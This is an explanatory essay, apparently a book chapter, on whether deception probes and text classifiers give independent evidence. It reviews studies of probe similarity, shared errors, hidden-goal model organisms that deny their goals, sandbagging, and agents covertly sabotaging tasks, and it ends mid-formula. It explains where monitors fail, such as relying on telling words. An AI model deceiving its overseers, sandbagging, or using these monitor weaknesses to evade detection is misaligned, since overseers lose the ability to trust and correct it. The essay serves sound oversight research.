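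Sensors that use different physical signals can still miss the same thing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, describe a self-driving golf cart with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar was part of a safety monitor that was supposed to detect obstacles in the cameras' blind spot. In a laboratory test, it either missed an obstacle there or misjudged the distance. The problem hadn't appeared in a fully virtual simulation, and a list of the sensors and what they measure would not have revealed it.

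In common-cause analysis, engineers look for conditions that could defeat several safeguards at once, such as a power cut, a maintenance error or a mistaken design assumption. They work out which safeguards would fail under each condition, then change the design to remove the condition or make it less likely. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. They suggest that software developers may need an equivalent of this hardware analysis, instead of trusting that separate teams will happen to make different mistakes.

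*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) uses CERN's Large Hadron Collider to illustrate both the value of separate safety systems and their limits. ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors, has a safety system that can shut down equipment independently of the normal controls, so a fault in those controls need not disable the protection too. But in 2008 an electrical fault elsewhere in the collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a rate well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Engineers then revised the worst-case scenario and the protective measures.

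A team could analyse the trading agent's detectors in the same way. It would list conditions such as role-play, labels from one source and a threshold-setting sample that contains no fiction, then work out which detectors each condition could mislead. The team could still underestimate a condition on its list, as the engineers at CERN did.

### From programs to detectors

These experiments show that separately built systems often don't make independent errors, but none of them tested probes, and their figures don't transfer to deception detectors. The tenfold excess in Knight and Leveson's experiment was possible partly because their programs failed so rarely. If two detectors each flag 10% of honest answers, a tenfold excess would mean that all their false alarms coincide.

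Joint failures are also harder to notice in detectors, which answer only yes or no, than in programs that each produce 241 outputs and can fail in different ways. Two probes on one language model also have more in common than two programs written by different students from the same specification. The rate at which two detectors err together should therefore be measured on deceptive and honest answers rather than inferred from programs written for a simulated missile-launch task.

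## When do two probes read the same internal feature?

Two probes on one language model both read that model's activations, so training may lead them to the same feature. If they use the same feature, a second flag on the trading agent's denial mostly repeats the first. Researchers often check for this by comparing the probes' weights, which takes a few lines of code and no labelled answers. This check is unreliable because probes with similar weights can give different scores, and probes with very different weights can give nearly identical ones.

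### Four kinds of sameness

Suppose probes A and B both flag the denial. "The same feature" could then mean any of the following:

- Same direction: the two lists of weights point the same way in activation space.
- Same subspace: both directions lie within one small set of directions, such as a plane, though they may point different ways inside it.
- Same causal variable: both scores follow one internal quantity that the model uses later in its computation, so changing that quantity changes both scores and the model's behaviour.
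- Same function: the two probes give every input the same score, apart from a change of scale and a constant.

If A and B read the same layer and the same tokens, having the same direction guarantees that they compute the same function. Few other implications hold between items on the list. Two probes can lie in the same plane at right angles to each other and have unrelated scores. They can also have different weights but matching scores on every test answer, and their scores may then differ on answers unlike those in the test. Both may also read something that the model represents but never uses, in which case they share a feature but not a causal variable.

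When two probes' agreement is used as evidence, the function each probe computes matters most, because conditional independence is a claim about their scores. The causal variable behind those scores matters in untested situations, where probes that rely on the same proxy for the property fail together.

### Cosine and correlation

The usual measure of whether two directions match is their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. We can learn very little about the probes' scores from it.

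Two probes can read the same feature even when their weights have a cosine of 0, so comparing only the weights can make near-duplicate detectors look unrelated. For example, a layer might have only two numbers, each equal to a shared quantity z plus independent noise, where z has a variance of 9 and the noise on each number has a variance of 1. Probe A reads only the first number and probe B only the second, so their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine is 0. Each score has a variance of 10, of which z contributes 9, so the scores have a correlation of 9/10 = 0.9.

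Two probes can also have similar weights but uncorrelated scores. Suppose a layer has three numbers, of which the first never changes and the other two vary independently. Probes with weights (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9, but their scores have a correlation of 0 because the large weight they share multiplies a constant.

What the cosine leaves out is how the activations vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, put this back with the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of activation numbers varies together. For probes with weights a and b, the formula is

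similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores before the sigmoid. If all the numbers varied equally and independently, it would equal the ordinary cosine. In the two-number example, Σ has 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere, which gives 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9.

The difference between ordinary cosine and covariance-weighted similarity is large in real models. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes for truthfulness on Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers per token. Nearly all the variation in their data lay along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes can differ in thousands of the remaining directions with almost no effect on their scores. To see which measure better predicted a probe's performance on a different dataset, they trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another,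 and compared each with a probe trained on the second dataset. The covariance-weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variance in test AUROC, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the comparison to other models, layers and topics, the weighted measure always accounted for at least 93% of the variance, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%.

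An ordinary cosine also depends on the units of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions in a base model with those in a model derived from it. Without rescaling, the cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 between different splits of the same data, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated them. The paper rescales both models' activations in the same way before comparing directions, and doesn't interpret the raw cosines.

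*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five ways of training a deception probe and treats a cosine well below 1 as a sign of genuinely different directions. That is correct, but probes A and B in the two-number example also have genuinely different directions. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports cosines of at most 0.154 between the directions that separate hallucinated from correct answers in different datasets. According to the paper, the datasets may contain different types of hallucination, or differences in prompts, formatting and labelling may have changed the directions, and a low cosine is consistent with both explanations. Nor does a cosine of 0.154 show that the directions are unrelated, since random directions in a space of that size would have an average cosine of about 0.013.

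### Shared signal and shared error

Even the correlation between scores doesn't show whether two probes err together, because the scores of two good probes both rise with deception. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use a textbook result that separates the two sources of correlation. When half of the answers are deceptive,

covariance of the scores = average covariance within each group + ¼ × A's gap × B's gap

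where a probe's gap is the difference between its average scores for deceptive and honest answers. The last term is shared signal. The term before it is shared error, or at least shared variation that has nothing to do with whether the answer is deceptive.

The two-number example did not specify why z varies. In each row of the next table, the overall variance of z is 9, so the correlation between the scores is always 0.9.

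| Average z, honest and deceptive | Variance of z within each group | Correlation within each group | AUROC of each probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and 3 | 0 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| −2 and 2 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 0 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

In the top row, z is deception itself. Both probes are excellent and their errors are unrelated, so two flags are much stronger evidence than one. In the bottom row, z has nothing to do with deception and neither probe detects deception, although they agree just as closely. The middle row is probably the most realistic. The second probe adds little there, raising sensitivity from 1.63 to 1.71 according to the formula for combined sensitivity.

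A team can measure shared error directly by using the same similarity formula with the covariance matrix of the honest answers alone, then repeating it for the deceptive ones. These within-group results are the relevant ones for deciding whether two flags count as one piece of evidence or two. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte wanted to predict performance on new data, so they had good reason to use the total covariance, which did this better than the within-group version.

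### One feature read twice

The cost of sharing a feature is easiest to see with flags. Suppose both probes read a feature F, which is active in 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones. It might represent playing a dishonest character, for example. Each probe detects correctly whether F is active 99% of the time, and their misreadings are unrelated. The probabilities of a flag are:

- one probe, deceptive answer: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892
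- one probe, honest answer: 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108
- both probes, deceptive answer: 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.882
- both probes, honest answer: 0.1 × 0.99² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 0.098

One flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8.3, and two flags have 9.0. Someone who assumed independence and multiplied the single-flag ratios would get 68. If 1% of answers are deceptive, the probability of deception is 7.7% after one flag and 8.3% after two, but the multiplied ratio would give 41%.

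The first flag makes it almost certain that F is active. The second removes most of the remaining doubt about F, but it gives no further evidence about whether an answer with F active is deceptive. However many probes flag the answer, the ratio can't exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, the ratio from observing F directly.

Less accurate probes approach the same limit more slowly.

| Number of probes, all flagging | Likelihood ratio if each reads F with 80% accuracy | Likelihood ratio if each reads F with 99% accuracy |
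|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

In the column for 80% accuracy, adding a second and a third probe helps a lot, but only because it averages out the probes' errors in reading F. Training a single probe better would have had the same effect, and neither approach corrects the errors that occur where F and deception differ. A team could mistake the improvement for a sign that the probes are separate sources of evidence about deception.

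If F were active in every deceptive answer and no honest one, each flag would have a ratio of 99. The only errors would be unrelated misreadings, so multiplying would correctly give 9,801 even though the probes share F. But F has to track deception very closely for this to hold. If it is active in 99.9% of deceptive answers and 0.1% of honest ones, two flags have a ratio of about 900, while multiplying gives about 8,100. The gap is this large because F is active in 1 in 1,000 honest answers, while both probes misread an inactive F only 1 time in 10,000. The better the probes are at reading F, the more closely F has to match deception for multiplying to be approximately right.

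### What happens when researchers compare deception probes

Natarajan and colleagues looked for overlap among probes on Gemma 2 9B that differed only in their training instructions. They had a language model write 16 pairs of instructions, each for one type of deception, such as evasion, bluffing, forgery or white lies. Another seven pairs served as controls and covered non-deceptive behaviour such as jokes and role-play. They then calculated how strongly each probe's scores correlated with every other probe's, and grouped the probes that scored answers similarly.

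Natarajan and colleagues found five clusters. The seven controls formed one, and the 16 deception probes formed the other four: two clusters of six, one of three, and one containing only the counterfeit probe. In the tightest cluster, which included evasion, exaggeration and white lies, the correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers conclude that the 16 sets of instructions are different ways of reaching a smaller number of "deceptive intent" directions.

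The clusters are good evidence that 16 differently worded probes don't amount to 16 separate detectors, but weaker evidence that the shared part is an intention to deceive. The correlations are calculated over all the evaluation answers, so they mix shared signal with shared error. A rough calculation suggests that error, or some other variation unrelated to deception, accounts for most of the correlation. The single probe that Natarajan and colleagues selected for its overall performance had an average AUROC of 0.72. If two probes with that AUROC made unrelated errors on a balanced set of answers, and their scores followed bell curves, their overall correlation would be only about 0.15. To reach 0.84 overall, their scores would need a correlation of about 0.81 among the honest answers and among the deceptive ones.

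Some of the correlation between probes could come from differences among the ten evaluation datasets. If one dataset consists of long role-play and another of short factual answers, two probes may both score the first higher, which would raise the correlation even if their errors were unrelated within each dataset. Calculating correlations separately for honest and deceptive answers within each dataset would show how much of the correlation arises this way. The controls form their own cluster, but this shows only that the deception probes differ from them in some way, perhaps by responding to instructions that mention dishonesty.

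The wording of the instructions used to train a probe can also change what it reads. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes, and the model answered truthfully. The baseline probe, trained with the generic pair of instructions, flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe trained on overt lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline probe may respond to a failure to do what the role requires, and the other probe to whether the stated facts are correct. If so, a flag from both would rule out more innocent explanations than a flag from two probes in the tight cluster.

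They also created a test set for each of the 16 types of deception. In 8 of the 16 cases, the probe trained on a given type ranked among the best three on that type's test set, compared with 3 cases expected from random rankings. On several test sets, many probes did well. Together, these results suggest that the probes read a mixture of something shared across types of deception and something specific to each type.

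Kumar used principal components to test whether deception corresponds to a single direction. These components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. On four Gemma 3 models, a probe restricted to the first component had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80. With five components, the AUROC was above 0.90 on every model, and with the full activations it was at least 0.998. Kumar concludes that no single direction carries the signal and that probes combine many weak features.

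The first half of this conclusion doesn't follow. A linear probe reads a single direction however many components it combines, and Kumar's full probe read one almost perfectly. The experiment shows that this direction isn't the one along which activations vary most. It does support the idea that a probe draws on several components, each too weak to suffice alone. Kumar also randomly reversed the signs of the differences between honest and deceptive activations to test whether any component of those differences was larger than expected by chance, and found none. This test could hardly have found one, because reversing a difference doesn't change its size along any direction.

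Kumar's stronger evidence comes from testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 1.00 on similar lies, 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on a set where the model's answers contradicted its own beliefs. Retraining probes at the layer that suited the new dataset didn't improve average transfer. A probe trained on instructed lies and one trained on contradicted beliefs therefore read different things, at least in part. That makes their agreement more interesting than agreement within Natarajan and colleagues' tight cluster, but a detector that ranks some kinds of deception backwards provides weak evidence about those kinds.

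*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* helps reconcile these findings. It trains probes on role-play and tests them on other kinds of deception, including insider trading like the trading agent's. A probe using all the activations had an AUROC of 0.71 on one insider-trading dataset. The researchers then searched the first 100 principal components of the role-play data for the subset that transferred best. With about 15 components, a probe still trained only on role-play reached 0.93. The search used labelled insider-trading answers, so 0.93 is an upper bound on what someone could achieve without such labels. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of the texts that activated them, without any insider-trading data, the AUROC was 0.88.

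The components that transferred were not the ones the original probe weighted most heavily. So the role-play data contained a fairly general signal of deception, but ordinary training gave more weight to features specific to role-play. Two probes trained on that data would probably both pick up the general signal and the role-play features. They could agree on the trading agent's denial because of the general signal or because the agent's persona resembles the role-play examples. The researchers didn't change the components inside the model to see what they do, so the descriptions of them remain interpretations.

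Whether two deception probes read the same feature is often a matter of degree. If they share a general signal and differ in their dataset-specific parts, agreement between them makes the general signal the likelier explanation, but not if they share the dataset-specific parts. A single cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't show which part of the weights the probes have in common.

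### Right angles don't separate concepts

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues show that choosing directions at right angles does not guarantee that probes read different features. They trained a probe on several kinds of truth at once, including facts, logic and fiction, then removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. Repeating this gave five directions, all at right angles to each other, and each one distinguished true from false statements well across all the kinds of truth. Although the cosine between any two of these directions was 0, the probes' scores could still be highly correlated, as in the two-number example.

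The researchers also found directions that detected one kind of truth and were close to useless for the others. Pushing the model's activations along these specific directions made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along a general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction is therefore useful for detecting whether a statement is true, but the model may not use it to produce its answers. A deception probe could likewise be accurate while detecting a by-product of the computation that leads the trading agent to lie.

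Refusal is an example where several directions do affect behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control whether a model declines a harmful request. They looked for cones, which are sets containing a few basic directions and all their positive combinations, where every direction controls refusal. They required the basic directions to be at right angles so that the search couldn't return near-copies of one direction. To test a cone, they removed 256 of its directions from the model's activations, one at a time, and measured how often the model then complied. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Someone who found two of the basic directions separately and saw that their cosine was 0 might report two refusal mechanisms, although both directions control the same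 behaviour.

Wollschläger and colleagues propose representational independence as a stricter requirement than that two directions be at right angles. Roughly, two directions are independent if intervening on one leaves the model's representation along the other unchanged. A right angle at one layer can't ensure this, because later layers may mix the two. Suppose that at layer 15, quantities a and b lie along directions at right angles, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. If the next layer adds half of a to b, their correlation at layer 16 is 0.45, although the two directions are still at right angles. Removing a at layer 15 would also change the reading of b at layer 16.

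In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of interference for features found by sparse autoencoders. They generated sentences with four known properties and checked which property each feature followed: active or passive voice, past or present tense, sentiment, or subject area, such as science or fantasy. Most features responded to only one property, but each property was spread across many features, and adding more features kept helping noticeably until there were at least ten. Two autoencoder features that look like separate findings can therefore be fragments of one concept.

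The researchers then increased one feature at a time inside the model and used probes on the final layer to see which properties changed. Most features affected several properties, although the previous step's tests implied that a sentiment feature, for example, would change only sentiment. When the properties were nearly uncorrelated in the autoencoders' training data, the average change in a feature's own property was 25 to 33% of the combined change in the others, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. A few features were much more selective.

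But the features hardly interacted. If increasing one feature raised the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5 and increasing another raised them by 0.3, increasing both raised them by almost exactly 0.8. Adding the separate effects accounted for at least 93% of the variance in the joint effect across the combinations they tested. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint, meaning that they act on separate subspaces, and stress that disjoint features aren't independent if each one changes the other's concept. The models were small and the sentences simple and artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to deception in a large model, but the distinction between disjoint and independent features does. Even if the trading agent's two probes read separate subspaces, a change that affects one concept, such as a switch to role-play, could move both scores.

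The study also found that most methods, including probes trained with labels, became worse at telling two properties apart when their correlation in the training data was above 0.5. If most of the deceptive examples in a dataset are also role-play, two probes trained on it are likely to learn some combination of deception and role-play, whatever the angle between their directions.

### Different layers of one model

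Probes at different layers are probably the most common pair that researchers present as two sources of evidence. But the model computes its layer 25 activations from those at layer 15, and the residual stream normally carries any mistake at layer 15, such as representing a line of fiction as a lie, forward to layer 25.

A second probe can detect a property well on its own and still add nothing to the first. Suppose a probe at layer 15 has a sensitivity of 2. Ten layers later, its score is still present in the residual stream, but the layers in between have added unrelated variation with half the score's within-group variance. A probe that reads the total has a sensitivity of 2/√1.5 = 1.63, and its score has a within-group correlation of 0.82 with the first. These values are close to those of the earlier pair, with sensitivities of 2 and 1.6 and a correlation of 0.8, in which the second detector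 also added nothing.

Later layers can still be useful, because a linear probe can't read everything the activations contain. In the earlier example, where the denial was false exactly when two reports differed, no weighted sum of the reports could separate true from false. A later layer could compare the reports and represent the result along a single direction, which a linear probe could then read. Attention can also bring in information from other tokens. A probe that reads only the words of the denial at layer 15 may have no access to the tip, but by layer 25 the model may have moved information about the tip to those words. In both cases, the later probe can use information that was already in the model but that the earlier probe couldn't use.

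How much a probe's layer matters varies between datasets. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained several kinds of deception probe at about 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral Small 3.1 24B. On multiple-choice questions where a harmful context pressured the model to answer against its beliefs, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 at the shallower layer and 0.31 at the deeper one. The probes at the two layers therefore can't have given the same scores.

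On another dataset, where the model falsely denied knowing how to perform a dangerous task, changing the layer and the design made almost no difference. Five kinds of probe at two depths all had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they all tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than the false denials. These figures don't show whether the probes failed on the same answers, but they imply a lot of overlap. The best of the ten probes misranked 81% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, and the next best misranked 84%. Any two of the probes, even two that differed in both design and depth, must therefore have been wrong together on at least 65% of pairs.

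The model contained the information needed to do better. When Moustafa and colleagues asked a follow-up question and trained a probe on half of that dataset, it had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on the other half at both depths. The ten failing probes had all been trained on the same data, which contained other kinds of lies. The researchers suggest that the direction these probes learned is reversed when a model conceals dangerous knowledge.

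Sparse autoencoder features didn't provide a separate source of evidence either. At one layer of Gemma 2 27B, logistic regressions on autoencoder features and on the original activations had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other across all four datasets. This is unsurprising, since an autoencoder calculates its features from those activations.

### Can anyone count the mechanisms?

Tracing each probe's score back through the network may not settle whether A and B read the same feature. If the scores seemed to depend on different mechanisms, that would show the features were separate only if there were one correct account of which mechanisms the network contains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual standards for such accounts allow many.

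Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which takes two inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every possible explanation of certain kinds.

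The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and intervened on neurons to find ones that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match one or the other to the network.

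Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes and starting points. Fewer than 2% of the networks had a single match of the second kind, and none had a single circuit interpretation. Larger networks allowed more explanations. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. The final layers of a somewhat larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

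None of these networks closely resembles a large language model. The researchers accept that the problem might not arise in large language models, but they think someone would need to show why. Until then, anyone claiming that two deception probes rely on two mechanisms should name the standard they used and say whether an explanation with one shared mechanism would also meet it. Interventions strengthen such claims, but the XOR network shows that even perfect results under intervention can fail to rule out incompatible explanations.

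Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. For the trading agent's boss, a useful explanation would predict which honest answers both probes will flag. Someone can check that prediction against answers whose truth is known, and the result doesn't depend on whether the network contains one mechanism or two.

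## Does an activation probe see anything a text classifier does not?

Two probes on one model read activations from the same computation, so the trading agent's boss might trust the original pair, a probe and a text classifier, more. The usual argument for this pair is that the detectors have access to different information. A model that lies well will choose words that sound honest, and the text classifier has only those words. The probe reads the internal state behind them, which may still differ from an honest model's. The objection is that the model computed this state from words too, and that both detectors may have learned from the same labels.

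### The same denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case that a probe can use information a text classifier can't. The researchers tested probes on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Each organism in the study pursues a hidden goal and denies it when asked. In one comparison, two organisms deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure, which leaves a text classifier with almost no cues to tell them apart. A probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

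The probe was trained on about 150,000 transcripts, most of them simpler cases in which an assistant contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight organisms, just over 0.80 for two, and 0.63 for the last. The organisms' lies may have been easier to detect than most, because the researchers kept only those that a separate monitor could recognise from the organism's reasoning, which they then removed.

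The information was also available from the organisms' output probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to admitting and denying the lie. This simple score had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the organisms, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The advantage over a text classifier therefore came from having access to the model, whether through its output probabilities or its activations.

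In another test, the researchers asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, which these models often answer falsely. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. A text classifier built from a similar model might accept the same falsehoods, since language models often share mistakes. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled the answers for this test by reading them. The text therefore contained enough evidence for a classifier with different knowledge, so the test reveals a weakness only in certain text classifiers.

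### The activations come from the text

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the objection as a theorem. Let O be all the text available to the model at some point, A its activations, and Y the property to be detected. The model's weights are fixed, so the same text always produces the same activations, and A = f(O). It follows that

I(Y; A | O) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, once the text is known, the activations reveal nothing more about Y. The proof is short. Any rule for classifying activations is also a rule for classifying text, because one can run the model on the text and apply the rule to the result. A text classifier with no limits on its form could therefore do at least as well as any probe.

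The two organisms don't contradict this, because they have different weights and so the same text produces different activations in each. A text classifier given the identity of the organism that wrote each denial, and enough labelled examples from both, could learn which goals each one lies about. The probe didn't need those examples.

A probe can outperform a real, limited text classifier by using computation the monitored model has already done, or by drawing on text the classifier was not given. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task alongside their normal work. On one benchmark, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. At a 1% false positive rate, on the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor built from Kimi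 K3, another large model. The text monitors received the agent's actions, but not its reasoning or its system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. The agent's activations could still carry information from its instructions, so some of the probe's lead may come from text the monitors never received. An agent that sabotaged its work unprompted would have no such instructions in its context.

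Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a monitor with access to a model's internals can outperform one that reads the transcript, but only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. This holds for an ideal reader, but a weak text classifier can also fail on claims the transcript does settle. The trading agent's case contains both kinds of claim. The tip appears earlier in the conversation, so a careful reader can tell that the denial is false. It is harder to tell from the text whether the model meant to mislead its boss or was playing a part, and a probe might add new information there.

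One way to test whether a probe uses more than the text itself is to give the same text to a different model and train a second probe on that model's activations. If the second probe does equally well, the first isn't using anything specific to the monitored model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies this test to probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On mathematical questions, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on other models. On factual questions, they did no better for two of the three models tested, and had only a small advantage over probes on an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for purposes such as search.

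This result doesn't rule out private information. If most models succeed and fail on the same questions, a probe that recognises hard questions will predict any model's success fairly well. A signal specific to one model would matter mainly where the models differ, as the two organisms do.

### What happens when the telling words are gone

Even if the activations contain something that is hard to get from the text, a probe may not have learned to use it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In the unfiltered evaluations, the text can reveal the behaviour, for example when a system prompt asks for it or the model describes it in its reasoning. Filtering out these tokens, which is normal practice when evaluating monitors that read a model's output, lowered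 the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points (a point is 0.01).

They also trained model organisms that show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these, the bias probe's AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the sandbagging probe's was 0.51, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe was therefore close to guessing, although its unfiltered score made it look like a good detector.

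The meaning of any signal that survives the filtering depends on where the filtering takes place. If the model reads the whole prompt and only the probe skips the revealing tokens, attention may already have copied their content to later positions that the probe still reads, so the remaining signal could come from the same words. Removing the tokens from the model's input prevents this but may change the model's behaviour. The organisms avoid this problem because their training instilled the behaviour, but their answers can still contain subtler clues. For instance, a decision may itself reveal a bias. To attribute the remaining signal to the internal state, researchers would have to show that a good text classifier can't find it in the same filtered transcripts.

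A large fall doesn't show that the activations lack the information either. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that an earlier study of hidden-goal organisms found probes ineffective, but their probes, trained on more varied data, worked well on most of the same organisms. The probes did worst on an organism trained to sandbag in mathematics, where the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers argue that without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag its denial, but a team relying on the probe would still have missed the sandbagging until the text contained evidence of it.

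Other studies have found similar reliance on surface text. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. Activations still differed between malicious and harmless prompts, but the probes' fixed weights now usually scored the harmless prompts higher. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that evaluation-awareness probes, which are meant to show whether a model recognises a test, respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions.

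Findings like these affect how much agreement between the two detectors should count as evidence. If the probe and the text classifier both respond to words such as "confidential" and "insider" in the trading agent's conversation, both will flag an honest agent that explains why it refused to use a tip. In that case, the probe is only detecting the wording indirectly, through the activations.

### An error that the model never mentions

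A probe can also detect something that the model's own expressions of doubt don't reveal. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems that take two to four steps, and made versions in which one step had a wrong answer and the later steps followed from it. The five models they tested rarely expressed doubt. Four never hedged, and when asked for a confidence score, models mostly gave one of two extreme values, which were equally likely to accompany a wrong answer.

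Linear probes distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 on every model. The best of six signals calculated from the models' output probabilities reached 0.69. The probes also detected kinds of error that were not in their training data, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case, so they had learned more than features specific to the errors they were trained on.

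This is good evidence that a probe adds information beyond a model's stated confidence. It is weaker evidence that a probe adds information beyond a text classifier, because the wrong number is in the text and a reader can find it by redoing the sum. None of the six signals was a classifier trained to read the transcript, so a language model that checks the arithmetic might do as well as the probe.

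The same probes could not predict whether the inserted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures may be imprecise, because the inserted errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points and few traces may have counted as failures, but the pattern was the same on all five models. A flag from such a probe is strong evidence that an earlier step is wrong, but it barely helps predict whether the model will recover. Likewise, a probe that detects the false statement in the trading agent's denial may be little help in judging whether the model intended to deceive.

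### Adding activations to a text monitor

A more direct approach is to give a monitor the text, then add the activations and measure the improvement. Researchers call this improvement a black-to-white performance boost, and Parrack and colleagues based a 2025 comparison of deception probes on it. Gao makes the same kind of comparison for other properties. In each setting, one monitor uses only visible information, a second uses activations, and a third combines their scores. The table gives each monitor's AUROC and the share of positive cases it caught at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

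| What the monitor predicts | Text only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | 0.940, 38% | 0.945, 50% | 0.957, 64% |
| Refusal by Llama 3.2 3B | 0.899, 61% | 0.934, 72% | 0.935, 72% |
| Agent follows an instruction planted in a tool's output | 0.786, 5% | 0.803, 5% | 0.799, 3% |

For high-stakes conversations, combining the activation and text monitors caught far more cases than either alone, so each added information the other lacked. The gain over text alone was 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). For refusals, activations improved on text by about 11 points, but adding text to activations gave no improvement, so the text monitor's score added very little to the activation monitor's.

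The activations did not help in the third setting, although with only 38 positive cases a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. In a fourth, where an agent used a web browser, there were too few safe examples to set a threshold, and the small rise in AUROC could have been due to chance.

The text monitor for high-stakes conversations used only word patterns, so part of the gain there may come from comparing activations with a weak monitor. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes performed similarly to medium-sized language models that read the same kind of conversation. The refusal monitor was stronger and included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which makes the 11-point gain there more persuasive. Both gains show that activations improved on the specific text monitor used, but Gao doesn't regard either as evidence of privileged information.

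### Does a better combination mean more independent errors?

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They built three detectors for exchanges in which a model gives harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One was a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the other two were external text classifiers. The small classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one from an internal model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5. They tested all three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain such information.

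The researchers combined pairs of detectors by taking a weighted average of their logits, which are the scores before the sigmoid:

combined logit = α × first logit + (1 − α) × second logit

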